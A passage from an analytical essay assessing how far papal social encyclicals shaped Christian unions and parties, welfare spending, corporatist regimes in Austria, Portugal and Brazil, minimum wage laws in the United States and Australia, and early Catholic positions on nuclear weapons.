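Leo's appeal to Christian workers to organize had some results, but they came slowly. In Germany, Catholic and Protestant miners in the Ruhr founded a Christian union in 1894, and a national federation followed around the turn of the century. By 1913 the German Christian unions had roughly 340,000 members, against about 2.5 million in the socialist unions. In Belgium, where a Dominican priest named Georges Rutten ran the organizing campaign, the Christian unions had about 100,000 members on the eve of the First World War, not far behind the socialists. Italian Catholics formed a national confederation in 1918. By 1920 it claimed more than a million members, most in farming, while its socialist rival had about two million. The Christian unions' international federation started in 1920 with around 3.4 million members, compared with more than 20 million in the socialist-led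 one.

By these numbers, Christian unions were a large minority in several countries but seldom the main force behind labor law. They mattered most where governments needed Catholic votes. A Christian union could tell a Catholic party that the party's own members wanted a bill, which a socialist union could not.

It is uncertain how much of this growth the encyclical caused. The Belgian movement traces its origins to an antisocialist league of cotton workers in Ghent in 1886, five years before the encyclical. Employers and priests had reasons to want an alternative to socialist unions even without the pope's recommendation. Leo's letter did remove an objection, because some Catholics had regarded any union as a step toward socialism. But the German unions admitted both Protestants and Catholics, and German bishops quarreled for years over whether to allow this. In 1912 Pope Pius X said he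 preferred purely Catholic associations but would tolerate mixed ones.

The Volksverein, a mass association for adult education and social reform, may have had more effect on law than the unions did. German Catholics founded it in 1890, a few months before the encyclical, and it had about 800,000 members by 1914. Its staff trained union officials and wrote pamphlets on social policy. One of them, the priest Heinrich Brauns, was Germany's labor minister from 1920 to 1928 and got the unemployment insurance law of 1927 passed. His career is the closest example in European labor law of the process Pius XI described, in which the Church's teaching forms people who then legislate. But a Liberal government in Britain had introduced compulsory unemployment insurance in 1911, so Brauns's training explains his role in the law better than it explains why Germany adopted one.

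### Parties that the bishops did not want

Catholic parties were the other route into law, and most of the important ones were older than *Rerum Novarum*. According to Taraktaş (2022), the movements behind them began in the 1850s, when Catholics organized against anticlerical attacks, and started organizing workers in the 1870s. The Centre Party was founded in 1870, and Belgium's Catholic Party won power in 1884 after a bitter fight over religious education in state schools. National churches helped to found only some of these parties, according to an essay in Boston Review. Citing the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, the essay adds that the parties aimed, especially in Germany and the Low Countries, to resist anticlerical governments on matters such as schooling and the family.

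Kalyvas argues that nobody planned these parties. The bishops wanted the Church's privileges back, conservative politicians wanted to beat the liberals at the next election, and lay activists wanted to rebuild a Christian society. The bishops feared that a mass movement would provoke the liberals and escape clerical control, so they accepted one only after liberal governments had pressed them hard. The movement succeeded, and its leaders gained voters, offices and interests of their own, which they did not want to give up.

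In 1887 Leo XIII let Germany's Centre Party know that he wanted it to support Bismarck's army bill, as part of a settlement between Germany and the Church, but the party's leaders refused. Ten years after *Rerum Novarum* he issued another encyclical, *Graves de Communi Re*, insisting that "Christian democracy" should mean charitable work among the people and have no political meaning. In the 1920s the Vatican withdrew its support from the Italian People's Party, a Catholic party with an ambitious program of social reform, and sought an understanding with Mussolini.

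The Catholic parties grew out of conflicts over schools. Once they existed, they needed a social program that could hold workers, farmers, shopkeepers and employers together, and the encyclicals supplied one that no Catholic faction could easily denounce. The parties' labor wings gained most, since they could quote a pope against their own party's employers. This history weakens a simple version of the formation view, in which popes taught and the faithful then built parties to carry out the teaching.

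### What Christian democratic governments did to social spending

After 1945 the parties that descended from this movement governed much of Western Europe. In *Social capitalism*, van Kersbergen (1995) argued that they had built a distinct kind of welfare state. It spent heavily, but mostly on cash payments tied to a worker's occupation and past earnings, so it protected families from misfortune without making incomes much more equal. He based the argument largely on Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and traced the parties' outlook to social Catholicism. Gabriel (2009) recalled that the book caused a stir because it departed from the views of van Kersbergen's teacher, Gøsta Esping-Andersen, the best-known scholar in the field.

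Huber, Ragin and Stephens (1993) ran the most careful early statistical test in *Social Democracy, Christian Democracy, Constitutional Structure, and the Welfare State*. They used annual data on 17 democracies from the 1950s to the 1980s. For each country, they added up the years religious parties had governed since 1946, counting years in coalition in proportion to the party's share of the government. They estimated how social spending varied with that total, controlling for national income, unemployment, the elderly share of the population and years of left-wing government, among other factors.

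Each additional year of government by religious parties was associated with social security benefits about 0.17 percentage points of GDP higher, and the estimate ranged only from 0.166 to 0.174 across four statistical methods. By this estimate, a country where a Christian democratic party governed alone for twenty years would have benefits 3.4 percent of GDP higher (20 × 0.17) than an otherwise similar country with no such government. If the party held half the governing seats in a coalition, the difference would be 1.7 percent. Each additional step on the scale of constitutional obstacles to reform, such as federalism or a strong second chamber, was associated with benefits 0.5 to 0.7 points lower, which would offset three or four years of Christian democratic rule.

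Left-wing parties had their clearest effect on the total size of government, and religious parties on cash transfers. Left-wing government was also associated with more redistribution and a more equal distribution of income. Religious-party government showed no significant link with either, although comparable figures on inequality existed for only 10 of the 17 countries.

So the parties seem to have mattered, roughly in the direction Catholic teaching would suggest. The study is much weaker evidence that the teaching itself was the cause.

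Huber and colleagues measured which parties governed but not what their members believed. They noted that Christian democratic parties drew votes from farmers, small business owners, professionals and workers, and that a welfare state offering security without much redistribution would suit such a coalition whatever its religion. They also tried several ways of grouping parties and chose to combine Catholic and Protestant ones because that gave the strongest and most stable results, which may have inflated the estimate. They had 31 yearly observations per country, but a country changes little from one year to the next, so in effect they were comparing 17 cases. Some causes were too closely correlated to separate, such as years of left-wing government and the elderly share of the population (0.71).

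Political competition may matter as much as religious conviction. Huber and colleagues concluded from their historical work that Christian democrats were most likely to spend generously when they faced a strong left and a strong labor movement. Leaders in that position would have had reason to offer pensions with or without *Rerum Novarum*. In Germany and Italy after the war, left-wing parties proposed a single national insurance scheme for everyone. Christian democrats sided with the groups that already had better schemes and restored the older, separate funds. Subsidiarity could explain that choice, but the parties' interest in protecting their voters could explain it equally well.

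Protestantism complicates the comparison further. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Manow argued that Calvinist and free-church Protestants distrusted the state and slowed social legislation where they were influential. His main example is the Dutch Anti-Revolutionary Party, a Calvinist party that belonged to nearly every government between 1901 and 1940 and often voted against social laws. Lutheran state churches, as in Sweden, raised little objection to state welfare. If Manow is right, Catholic countries may look generous partly because Calvinist and free-church opposition slowed social legislation elsewhere.

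Van Kersbergen later revised his own view. In 2006 he and Manow wrote that explaining the continental welfare state as an expression of Catholic doctrine was "historically inadequate". They argued that religion had shaped it more through political conflict than through ideas. Where Church and state had fought over schools, religious parties formed and drew in both workers and the middle class, and these cross-class parties later produced the continental model. In this account, papal teaching was one influence on the parties' outlook, but the school conflict was the main cause.

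The effect may also have been limited to the decades when welfare states were growing. Allan and Scruggs (2004) noted that many studies found both Social Democrats and Christian Democrats important in that expansion, while similar studies found little evidence of party influence after the late 1970s. Huber and Stephens argued in later work that a country's type of welfare state depended on which party family had governed longest. Both can be true, since a party can set the design of a pension system and later lose the power to change its cost.

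### Two regimes that borrowed from Quadragesimo Anno

In 1931 Pius XI went beyond wages and insurance and proposed reorganizing the economy. He wanted employers and workers in each industry to belong to a common self-governing body, so that they would cooperate as members of one trade instead of fighting as classes. He tied this scheme, which writers call corporatist, to subsidiarity and stressed that people should be free to form associations and choose their rules.

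Pius then described, without naming it, the system Mussolini had introduced in Italy. The state recognized one syndicate for each side of an industry, everyone in the trade had to pay dues, and strikes were illegal. Pius listed the system's "obvious advantages", including cooperation between classes and the repression of socialist organizations, but added that some people feared the state was replacing free activity and using the system for political ends. Oswald von Nell-Breuning, the German Jesuit who drafted most of the encyclical, later said the pope had written this part himself. Readers could take the passage as a polite criticism of Fascism or as a qualified endorsement.

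Engelbert Dollfuss, the Austrian chancellor, had ruled without parliament since March 1933. He chose to read *Quadragesimo Anno* as support and said openly that he meant to put it into practice. In February 1934 his forces crushed an uprising by socialist workers. He banned the Social Democratic Party and its unions, and on 1 May he proclaimed a constitution that described Austria as a Christian, German, federal state on a corporatist basis. The government also ended the Christian unions' independence by putting all employees into a single federation under its control. The regime planned seven occupational bodies but had set up only two, for agriculture and the public service, when Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

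In Portugal, António de Oliveira Salazar, a former Catholic politician, introduced a constitution in 1933 that defined the country as a corporatist republic. A labor statute that year replaced free unions with official syndicates and made strikes illegal. Salazar's supporters cited the encyclicals, but the statute closely followed Mussolini's Labor Charter of 1927. The corporations meant to sit at the top of the system did not appear until the 1950s.

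The Austrian case is strong evidence that a papal text influenced a constitution, perhaps stronger than any evidence of influence on protective labor law. Dollfuss named his source, and the constitution's vocabulary matches it. He adopted the organization of society by occupation and the hostility to class conflict, but left out the freedom of association that Pius had insisted on in the same pages. Pius did not condemn the result. Both men already held power and had other reasons to want the unions gone, so the encyclical did not create either dictatorship, but it gave them a respectable name for what they were doing. An account of the teaching's influence that includes family pay or pensions must include this too.

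### Codetermination in German coal and steel

Pius's milder proposal in the same encyclical fared differently. He thought it advisable, "so far as is possible", to modify the wage contract so that workers shared in ownership, management or profits. Twenty years later, West Germany's Codetermination Act of May 1951 gave workers a large share in the management of coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. Each company had to have a supervisory board, usually of eleven members, with equal numbers from the workers' and shareholders' sides and a neutral member to break ties. It also needed a labor director on its management board, whom the shareholders could not appoint against the votes of the workers' representatives.

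German Catholics had asked for something similar in 1949, when a national Catholic congress at Bochum declared that workers had a natural right to a say in their firms' decisions. Pope Pius XII thought this went too far and tried to restrain them. In June 1950, less than a year before the act passed, he told a Catholic audience that neither the employment contract nor the nature of a business gave workers a right to share in economic management.

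The act had other, more immediate causes. German law had put works councillors on company boards in 1922. In 1947, steel companies in the British occupation zone had begun to give workers half the seats on supervisory boards, and the unions feared that workers would lose these seats when German law replaced occupation rules. The union leader Hans Böckler, a Social Democrat, threatened a strike, and more than 90 percent of the steelworkers and miners who voted supported one. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, a Catholic and a Christian Democrat, negotiated an agreement with Böckler in January 1951.

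Catholic teaching did affect the vote that followed. The Free Democrats, Adenauer's liberal coalition partners, opposed the bill, and it passed with the support of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. A conservative party without a Catholic labor wing might well have sided with the employers. This is only plausible, because Adenauer also badly wanted to avoid a strike in the industries on which recovery depended. The unions had made a concession necessary, and Catholic teaching probably made it easier for Christian Democrats to defend.

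### Poland, where the union came before the encyclical

Pope John Paul II, the former archbishop of Kraków, visited Poland in June 1979 and spoke to millions of people. In July 1980 the communist government raised meat prices, and strikes spread. On 31 August strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk won an agreement that allowed independent unions. The resulting union, Solidarity, grew to nearly 10 million members in a country of about 36 million. John Paul issued *Laborem Exercens* on 14 September 1981, between the two sessions of Solidarity's first national congress. The encyclical called unions an indispensable part of modern social life and defended the priority of labor over capital.

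Solidarity already existed when John Paul II issued *Laborem Exercens*, so the encyclical did not create the union. If anything, the union influenced the encyclical, though John Paul had been thinking about work since he labored in a quarry and a chemical plant during the German occupation. Solidarity's delegates then cited the encyclical in their program as a fresh stimulus to their own work.

John Paul's visit is a better candidate. Volunteers organized huge gatherings with little help from the state, and many who took part said afterwards that they had seen for the first time how many others thought as they did. Poles had struck in 1956, 1970 and 1976, before there was a Polish pope, and none of those strikes produced a lasting national union. But by the time he arrived, intellectuals had also set up a committee to defend workers after the 1976 strikes, and activists in Gdańsk had founded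 an illegal free trade union in 1978. Solidarity arose only once, so no comparison can separate the effect of the visit from that of the committee or the price rise.

Poland's bishops were more cautious than the strikers. On 26 August 1980, while workers still occupied the shipyard, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński preached a sermon urging restraint, and state television broadcast parts of it. This resembles the bargain Grzymala-Busse describes, in which a government that fears for its survival turns to a church to calm the public. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and dissolved Solidarity the next year. The union regained its legal status only in April 1989, after talks in which Church representatives took part as observers. In Poland the Church helped labor law more through its standing with both sides than through any document about labor.

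## Minimum wage laws that can be traced to Catholic drafters and ideas

Catholic influence is easier to trace in the American minimum wage than in European labor laws, which had many sponsors at once, because a few identifiable people connect the American minimum wage to *Rerum Novarum*. John A. Ryan, a priest from Minnesota, read the encyclical, wrote a book on the living wage and drafted bills, and a former student of his led the campaign for Oregon's law. Lawyers and historians have claimed similar origins for Australia's basic wage and Brazil's labor code.

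The case that Catholic teaching shaped a minimum wage law is strong if documents from the time show that a drafter knew the teaching, if the law contains something the drafter's other sources would not have supplied, and if the law would probably have failed or looked different without that drafter. Recollections from decades later are weaker evidence.

### Ryan's living wage in dollars

Ryan was born in 1869 and grew up on a farm. The historian Eric Foner, quoted in the Intercollegiate Studies Institute essay, wrote that the family sympathized with the land reformer Henry George, the Knights of Labor and the Populists, the farmers' party of the 1890s. Ryan read *Rerum Novarum* in 1894. According to *John A. Ryan* (1995), an essay in the proceedings of the Catholic Theological Society of America, the encyclical confirmed his existing interest in economic justice, gave him a religious warrant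 for it, and led him to believe that the state could intervene in the economy without becoming socialist.

Ryan published his doctoral dissertation as *A Living Wage* (1906) and dedicated it to Richard Ely, a Protestant economist at the University of Wisconsin whose writings had first drawn Ryan to economics. In the preface he thanked the English socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb and the economist John Hobson above all other writers. His facts and much of his economics came from secular authors.

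His moral argument was closer to Leo's. He held that God made the earth to sustain everyone, so all people have an equal claim to live from it, which takes effect when they do useful work. Those who control land and workplaces must let others earn a living there on reasonable terms. A laborer who lives only on wages can therefore claim a wage that supports a decent life, and a man can claim enough for a family. Ryan called this a natural right, which people have because they are persons, not because a government grants it.

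Leo gave no figure, so Ryan worked one out. He started from a federal survey of 2,132 families of cotton workers in 1891, took the average spending on each item among families that paid for it, and adjusted the amounts.

| Yearly item | Survey average | Ryan's allowance | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | $287.06 | $235.00 | A little more than one very thrifty housewife spent |
| Rent | $72.58 | $84.00 | Decent rooms cost at least $7 a month |
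| Books and newspapers | $5.35 | $10.00 | The average was "ridiculously small" |
| Amusements and vacations | $9.36 | $20.00 | Workers in Europe spent about three times the average |
| Alcohol | $15.98 | $10.00 | Reduced without comment |
| Life insurance, sickness and death | $42.53 | $0 | The worker could save for these while young |
| All items, including those not shown | $687.02 | $601.03 | |

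Ryan rounded the total to $600 a year, or $2.10 a day for a man out of work 8 percent of the time. He concluded that anything less was not a living wage in any American city, and that even $600 was too little in the largest cities. He estimated that at least 60 percent of adult male workers earned less than $600. John Mitchell, the miners' union leader, had already given $600 as the minimum for a family living by the "American standard", so the figure was not distinctively Catholic.

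Economists had objected that higher wages would raise prices, leaving workers no better off. Ryan answered with a calculation from the Webbs. British wage earners bought at most two fifths of what the country produced. If wages rose by £50 million and employers spread the whole cost evenly across their prices, workers would pay at most £20 million of it as customers and keep at least £30 million. He also expected employers to cover part of the cost from profits and by using better machinery. The more serious objection was that some workers would lose their jobs, and he admitted that nobody could calculate this effect beforehand.

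### From the book to the first state laws

Ryan wanted each state to set up a commission that would fix minimum wages by industry and locality, much as state commissions already fixed railway fares. He cited the wage boards of Victoria, in Australia, and the arbitration court of New Zealand as working examples. He knew that some workers in Victoria secretly handed part of their pay back to their employers, but thought a law that reached even a fifth of the underpaid would be worth having.

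In 1909 he published a wider program of reform that included a legal minimum wage, an eight-hour day and unemployment insurance. *Who Was John A. Ryan*, a page from the archives of the Catholic University of America, notes that others had proposed many of these measures long before and that several were already on their way to becoming law. It credits him with writing model minimum wage bills for Minnesota and Wisconsin and testifying for them as an expert in both states.

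Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912. Its commission could only recommend rates and publish the names of employers who ignored them. Eight more states followed in 1913: California, Colorado, Minnesota, Nebraska, Oregon, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin.

The Catholic role is best documented in Oregon. Edwin O'Hara, a Portland priest who had studied under Ryan at the St. Paul seminary, led the campaign of the local Consumers' League. In 1912 the league sent Caroline Gleason, a young Catholic social worker, to collect figures on women's pay and living costs, and she took factory jobs to do it. O'Hara then presented the bill to the legislature, and the governor appointed him to chair the commission that enforced the law. The commission set a minimum of $8.64 a week for experienced women in Portland factories.

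Ryan had argued mainly for a man's right to support a family, but these laws covered only women and minors, and the state commissions asked what a single woman needed to support herself. Reformers left men out because lawyers expected judges to strike down a wage law that covered them. In 1908 the Supreme Court had upheld Oregon's limit on women's working hours because it considered women physically weaker, and the lawyers hoped the same reasoning would protect a wage law for women.

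Catholic drafters had a documented part in three of the nine states' laws. Historians usually credit the other six to women's organizations, some unions and progressive politicians. Ryan's students and colleagues also campaigned in Ohio, which passed no minimum wage law until 1933. Minnesota and Wisconsin had strong progressive movements and might well have acted without Ryan. O'Hara's absence would more likely have mattered, since he organized the research, the lobbying and then the enforcement in Oregon. But neighboring Washington passed a similar law the same year Oregon did.

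### Who else wanted a minimum wage

Florence Kelley, general secretary of the National Consumers' League, had built it into a national lobby for women workers. Around 1909 the league took up the minimum wage, and it supplied state campaigns with bills, statistics and lawyers. Ryan was a member, and O'Hara worked through its Oregon branch. Without the league, the priests would have had very few ways to get their ideas enacted. Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party also promised working women a "living wage" in its 1912 platform.

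The unions were divided. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, had published an article called "A Minimum Living Wage" in 1898, eight years before Ryan's book. But he opposed legal minimum wages for men because he feared that employers would treat the minimum as the maximum and that workers would stop needing unions.

Some progressive economists supported a minimum wage for harsher reasons. They expected it to push the least productive workers out of jobs and welcomed this, because they thought such people should be kept out of the labor market, in institutions if necessary, and discouraged from having children. Sidney Webb argued in 1912 that the worst way to treat people he considered unemployable was to let them compete freely for wages. Several American economists made similar arguments, some of them about immigrants.

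Ryan borrowed the Webbs' economics without this part. He applied the phrase "survival of the fittest" to employers, expecting the law to drive out incompetent firms that survived only by underpaying. He wanted permits that would let workers of less than normal ability work for less than the minimum, so that they could keep their jobs. The religious premise seems to have made a difference here, because someone who believes that a person has a right to a livelihood from birth will count a worker's lost job as a harm done by the law.

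### The Supreme Court reversals and the federal law of 1938

Frank Stettler, an Oregon box manufacturer, sued O'Hara's commission. The Oregon Supreme Court upheld the law in 1914, and the United States Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in 1917, which left the Oregon decision standing. By 1923, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had passed minimum wage laws.

In April 1923, in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, the Supreme Court struck down the District of Columbia's minimum wage law by 5 to 3. Justice George Sutherland conceded "the ethical right of every worker, man or woman, to a living wage" but denied that this made any particular employer responsible for providing it. He reasoned that an employer who paid what the work was worth had not caused the worker's poverty. Ryan's argument depended on the opposite claim, that whoever controls access to a livelihood takes on the duty to provide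 a living wage.

The votes weaken any claim that Catholic teaching persuaded Catholics in power. The Court's two Catholics, Joseph McKenna and Pierce Butler, both voted with Sutherland. Like Ryan, Butler came from Minnesota and was a son of Irish immigrants. In 1936 he wrote the opinion striking down New York's minimum wage law.

In March 1937, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, the Court reversed itself and upheld Washington State's 1913 law by 5 to 4, with Butler dissenting. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that when employers pay less than it costs to live, taxpayers make up the difference and so subsidize those employers. His argument did not depend on Leo XIII's idea of natural justice, and was close to the one the Webbs had made about what they called parasitic trades.

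Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in June 1938, 47 years after the encyclical. It covered men as well as women in industries engaged in interstate commerce and set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, to rise to 40 cents within seven years. Lawyers in Roosevelt's administration drafted it, and O'Hara was by then a bishop in Montana. Congress settled on 25 cents after a long fight between northern and southern members and did not base the figure on a family budget. An employer could then require up to 44 hours a week without paying overtime, and a full year of those hours at the minimum wage earned $572 (0.25 × 44 × 52). That was less than the $600 Ryan had calculated from 1891 prices.

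Ryan had friends in the administration. According to Barga's *Ryan, Monsignor John A*, Labor Secretary Frances Perkins came to his seventieth birthday dinner in 1939, as did Justices Felix Frankfurter, William O. Douglas and Hugo Black. Black had introduced the wage bill as a senator in 1937, but Barga quotes a description of him as "a new friend", which suggests that the friendship may have begun after the bill. New Dealers may have honored Ryan because he agreed with them and defended Roosevelt on the radio.

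### The Bishops' Program of 1919

The strongest claims for Catholic influence on the New Deal rest on *The Bishops' Program of Social Reconstruction*, published on 12 February 1919. Governments, unions and churches were all publishing plans for the postwar economy at the time, and Ryan kept a file of more than forty of them. According to *The Bishop's Program of Social Reconstruction*, another page from the Catholic University archives, John O'Grady, the secretary of a Catholic committee on reconstruction, panicked in early December 1918 because he had no plan. He asked Ryan for one, and Ryan at first resisted, then dictated it to a typist two days later.

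The four bishops who ran the National Catholic War Council approved it. The United States had about a hundred bishops, and some Catholics disputed whether a voluntary wartime body could speak for the whole Church, though many bishops later endorsed the text. Under the rules John Paul II set in 1998, a committee statement like this would not count as official teaching.

| Ryan's proposal in 1919 | What Congress later enacted | Who was already there |
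| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum wage, rising to a full family wage for men | Fair Labor Standards Act (1938), without the family standard | Nine states by 1913, for women and minors |
| Insurance against unemployment and old age | Social Security Act (1935) | Progressive Party platform, 1912 |
| Taxing child labor out of existence | Ban in the Fair Labor Standards Act (1938) | Congress, which had passed a ban in 1916 that the Supreme Court struck down in 1918 |
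| Right to organize and bargain | National Labor Relations Act (1935) | The government's wartime labor board |
| National employment service | Wagner-Peyser Act (1933) | The government's wartime employment service |
| Public housing | Housing Act (1937) | Wartime federal housing for workers |
| Health insurance | Nothing in the New Deal | Labor reformers, with a model bill, from 1915 |
| Workers' share in management and ownership | Nothing in the New Deal | British employers and unions, in part |

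Six of the eight proposals became law at least in part, which is why admirers see the program as a blueprint. *Kwestia robotnicza w USA w I poł. XX w* (Graban 2017), an article on the American Church and the labor question, argues that the New Deal laws contain some of the program's demands and treats those laws as attempts to put Catholic proposals into practice. Barga quotes a judgment that Ryan's proposals during the Depression had a "tremendous influence" on the administration.

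The last column of the table suggests the opposite, because reformers or governments had already proposed or tried every item that Congress enacted. The 1995 essay on Ryan likewise found that most progressives of the day favored the program's policies. Congress did not take up the proposal that workers should become part owners, which was the closest to Leo's text, since Leo had wanted the law to turn as many people as possible into owners of property.

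Catholics and New Dealers may also have arrived at the same list because they had learned from the same people. Ely, whose books had led Ryan to economics, had also taught John R. Commons, the labor economist who trained a generation of Wisconsin reformers. Two of Commons's students, Edwin Witte and Arthur Altmeyer, did much of the work on the Social Security Act. On this evidence, Ryan's version looks more like an early match for New Deal laws than a blueprint for them, though it probably made those laws easier for Catholic voters to accept as consistent with their faith.

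Even that effect took time. Barga reports that most Catholic leaders thought the program too radical. Ryan's office supported a constitutional amendment on child labor, but in 1924 Cardinal William O'Connell of Boston had a statement against it read in every parish of his archdiocese. Massachusetts voters rejected the amendment by a wide margin in a referendum. Barga puts the Catholic vote at four to one against, which must be an estimate because there were no exit polls.

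### Whether the encyclical also held American labor back

Drake argues in *What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do* that Leo's rejection of socialism also limited what American workers could win, and this history gives the argument some support. In 1910 the American Federation of Catholic Societies set up a committee on social reform under Peter Dietz, a priest who backed unions and organized Catholic union officials to fight socialist influence inside them. In Germany and Belgium, Catholics who opposed socialism mostly joined their own unions, but in the United States they belonged to the American Federation of Labor alongside the socialists and could help outvote them. A socialist who challenged Gompers for the federation's presidency in 1912 won about 30 percent of the vote.

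But Gompers would probably have won without Catholic help, because hostile courts, employers' private police, ethnic divisions and an electoral system that disadvantages third parties also worked against American socialism. Drake's claim is plausible if Catholic help is treated as one cause among several, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

Opposing socialism also protected reformers. One rich man refused to give money to the Catholic University while it employed "that dashed Socialist, John Ryan". Ryan could reply that he had debated the Socialist leader Morris Hillquit in print in 1913 and had a pope on his side. The encyclical that made Catholics suspicious of socialist remedies also made his respectable. He and Hillquit differed little about the causes of poverty, and less than one might expect about how far the state should go. Ryan's main objection was to socialism's materialism,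 which he thought undermined religion and the family.

### Australia's Harvester judgment

An Australian court came closer than any American legislature to the family wage that Ryan wanted. A 1906 law required manufacturers of farm machinery to pay an excise duty unless they gave their workers "fair and reasonable" conditions, which Parliament did not define. In 1907 H. V. McKay, who made the Sunshine harvester, applied for an exemption, and Justice Henry Bournes Higgins had to decide what the words meant. He based his standard on "the normal needs of the average employee", meaning what a person needs to live decently in a civilized society. He reasoned that if market wages were enough, Parliament would have had no need to legislate.

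Higgins heard evidence from workers' wives about rent and food, and Macarthy (1967) later tabulated the household budgets put before the court. Higgins set the wage for an unskilled man at seven shillings a day, when the usual rate had been six at most. The wage was meant to keep a man, his wife and three children in "frugal comfort", as quoted in the Parliamentary Education Office's *Harvester Judgement*.

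The High Court declared the excise law invalid the following year. But Higgins presided over the federal arbitration court until 1921 and kept using his standard in its awards. It became the basic wage for most Australian men. Women received less because he assumed they had no family to support. In 1920 the head of a royal commission on the basic wage pointed out that industry was paying to support 450,000 wives and 2.1 million children who did not exist.

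Bob Hawke, a former prime minister, said in 2010 that *Rerum Novarum* had deeply influenced Higgins, and Michael Kirby, a former High Court judge, made a similar claim in 2004. Blackburn (1996), in *The Living Wage in Australia*, called the development a secularization of Catholic ethics on wages. Higgins was the son of a Church of Ireland clergyman, but he supported Irish Home Rule and was on good terms with the Catholic archbishop of Melbourne. The best textual clue is the phrase "frugal comfort", because an English translation of the encyclical that circulated in the 1890s required a wage that would keep the worker in "reasonable and frugal comfort".

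Frank Brennan, a Jesuit and lawyer, doubted the claim in an address that the Australian Catholic University published for the judgment's 110th anniversary (ACU 2017). He accepted that Higgins and Leo held similar views but wanted more evidence that one had caused the other. Higgins's own accounts, which Brennan quotes, do not mention the encyclical. Higgins wrote that he had worked with "no teacher other than experience", and told Frankfurter, then a Harvard law professor, that he and his colleagues had found their principles, or "invented" them, in a storehouse of justice and humanity.

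Other Australians had reached the same standard by other routes. Samuel Griffith, the chief justice whose court overturned the judgment, had introduced a bill in Queensland in 1890, the year before the encyclical, that set a minimum wage high enough to keep a laborer and his family in health and reasonable comfort. Seven shillings was already a familiar rate on public works. When Cardinal Patrick Moran explained the family wage to a Sydney audience in 1891, he said Australians already generally accepted it as common sense, according to *Cardinal Moran on the Rights and Duties of Labor*, a report in Papers Past. Higgins may have picked up Leo's phrase from newspapers or Catholic acquaintances without reading the encyclical, and he would probably have reached the same figure without it.

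### Brazil's labor code

Getúlio Vargas, Brazil's dictator, decreed the country's Consolidation of Labor Laws on 1 May 1943. Gadotti and Cavalcante (2023), in *As fontes materiais de inspiração da CLT*, compared the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* with the 84 points of the official explanatory statement signed by the labor minister, Alexandre Marcondes Filho. They concluded that the encyclical was beyond doubt one of the code's sources.

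The passages they matched are too general to support such a firm conclusion. The minister wrote of the highest standards of dignity and of social justice, praised the "Christian humanism" of Brazilian public life, and described employers and unions commenting on the draft to harmonize capital and labor. None of the quoted passages mentions Leo XIII or a rule he proposed. They offer one of them, a tribute to Vargas's genius, as evidence of Leo's belief in state intervention.

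They have better evidence outside the statement. In 1941 the government's labor department published the encyclical in Portuguese for its fiftieth anniversary. A Catholic-oriented institute held a national congress on social law in the encyclical's honor, with federal sponsorship. Arnaldo Süssekind, who served on the drafting commission, later listed the encyclical and the congress's conclusions among the code's sources, along with international labor conventions, court decisions and existing Brazilian statutes. The drafters plainly knew the text. However, Süssekind was speaking decades later and had a reason to stress Catholic sources, since he was rebutting the charge that the commission had copied Mussolini's Labor Charter.

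The legal scholar Arion Sayão Romita replied that nothing shows the encyclical influencing the wording of any provision. He pointed to the code's minimum wage, which was based on the worker's needs alone, not the family's. Leo's lack of clarity about families weakens this evidence, but Pius XI had settled the point twelve years before the code, so drafters who were closely following Catholic teaching would have included the family.

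The part of the code on unions contradicted the encyclical more directly. Süssekind conceded that this part, one of eleven, matched the Italian system. The government recognized and supervised a single union for each trade in a district, whereas Leo had defended association as a natural right that the state may not suppress. As in Austria and Portugal, a dictatorship adopted the pope's teaching on harmony between classes but left out the freedom of association he had attached to it.

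### How the three tracings compare

| | United States | Australia | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did a drafter know the teaching? | Yes, from Ryan's writings before the laws | Likely at second hand, but unproven | Yes, from government publications in 1941 and Süssekind's later testimony |
| Does the law contain something distinctively Catholic? | Little; state minimums covered single women's needs | A family wage and "frugal comfort", though the idea had other sources | Not in the minimum wage; the union rules contradict the teaching |
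| Would the law have come anyway? | Probably in most states; least certain in Oregon | Probably | Probably, since much of it was already law |
| Overall strength | Strong on how the idea traveled, moderate on effect in Oregon, weak for the 1938 law | Weak to moderate | Moderate on awareness, weak on content |

Catholic influence is best documented where the resulting law least resembles Catholic teaching. Ryan and O'Hara left a clear record, but they had to work through state legislatures, the Consumers' League and the courts, each of which changed what they could ask for. Higgins could write a family wage into a judgment by himself, but no one can show where he got the idea.

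All three countries also drew on the same institutional model, which came from Australasia rather than the Church. Ryan took his wage commissions from Victoria and New Zealand. Higgins ran a type of court that New Zealand had pioneered, and Gadotti and Cavalcante cite New Zealand and Australia as precedents for the power of Brazil's labor courts to set terms of employment. Frankfurter, who defended the Oregon law before the Supreme Court, admired Higgins's court and corresponded with him for years. Leo had suggested boards to settle wages but never described how one would work, so reformers looked to Victoria and New Zealand for working examples.

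## Nuclear weapons: what the teaching changed in state policy

Catholics who wanted labor laws had allies in unions, parties and ministries. On nuclear weapons, popes and bishops have mostly asked governments to act against the advice of their own generals. If a pope or bishop demonstrably changed a weapons decision, that would therefore be better evidence of influence than most of the wage laws.

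### How the moral position moved

*Pacem in Terris* came out in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. John XXIII accepted that fear of the weapons might deter anyone from starting a war deliberately, but he argued that an accident could still start one and that people everywhere had to live in fear of war. He concluded that the armed states should stop the arms race, cut their stockpiles equally and at the same time, and ban the weapons under effective controls. These steps all depended on agreement, and he did not ask any government to disarm alone. He also did not write that owning the weapons was wrong.

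In 1965 the Second Vatican Council applied the older rule that soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians to modern weapons, and condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as "a crime against God and man". It called the arms race a trap but left open whether a country may keep weapons that it must never use in this way.

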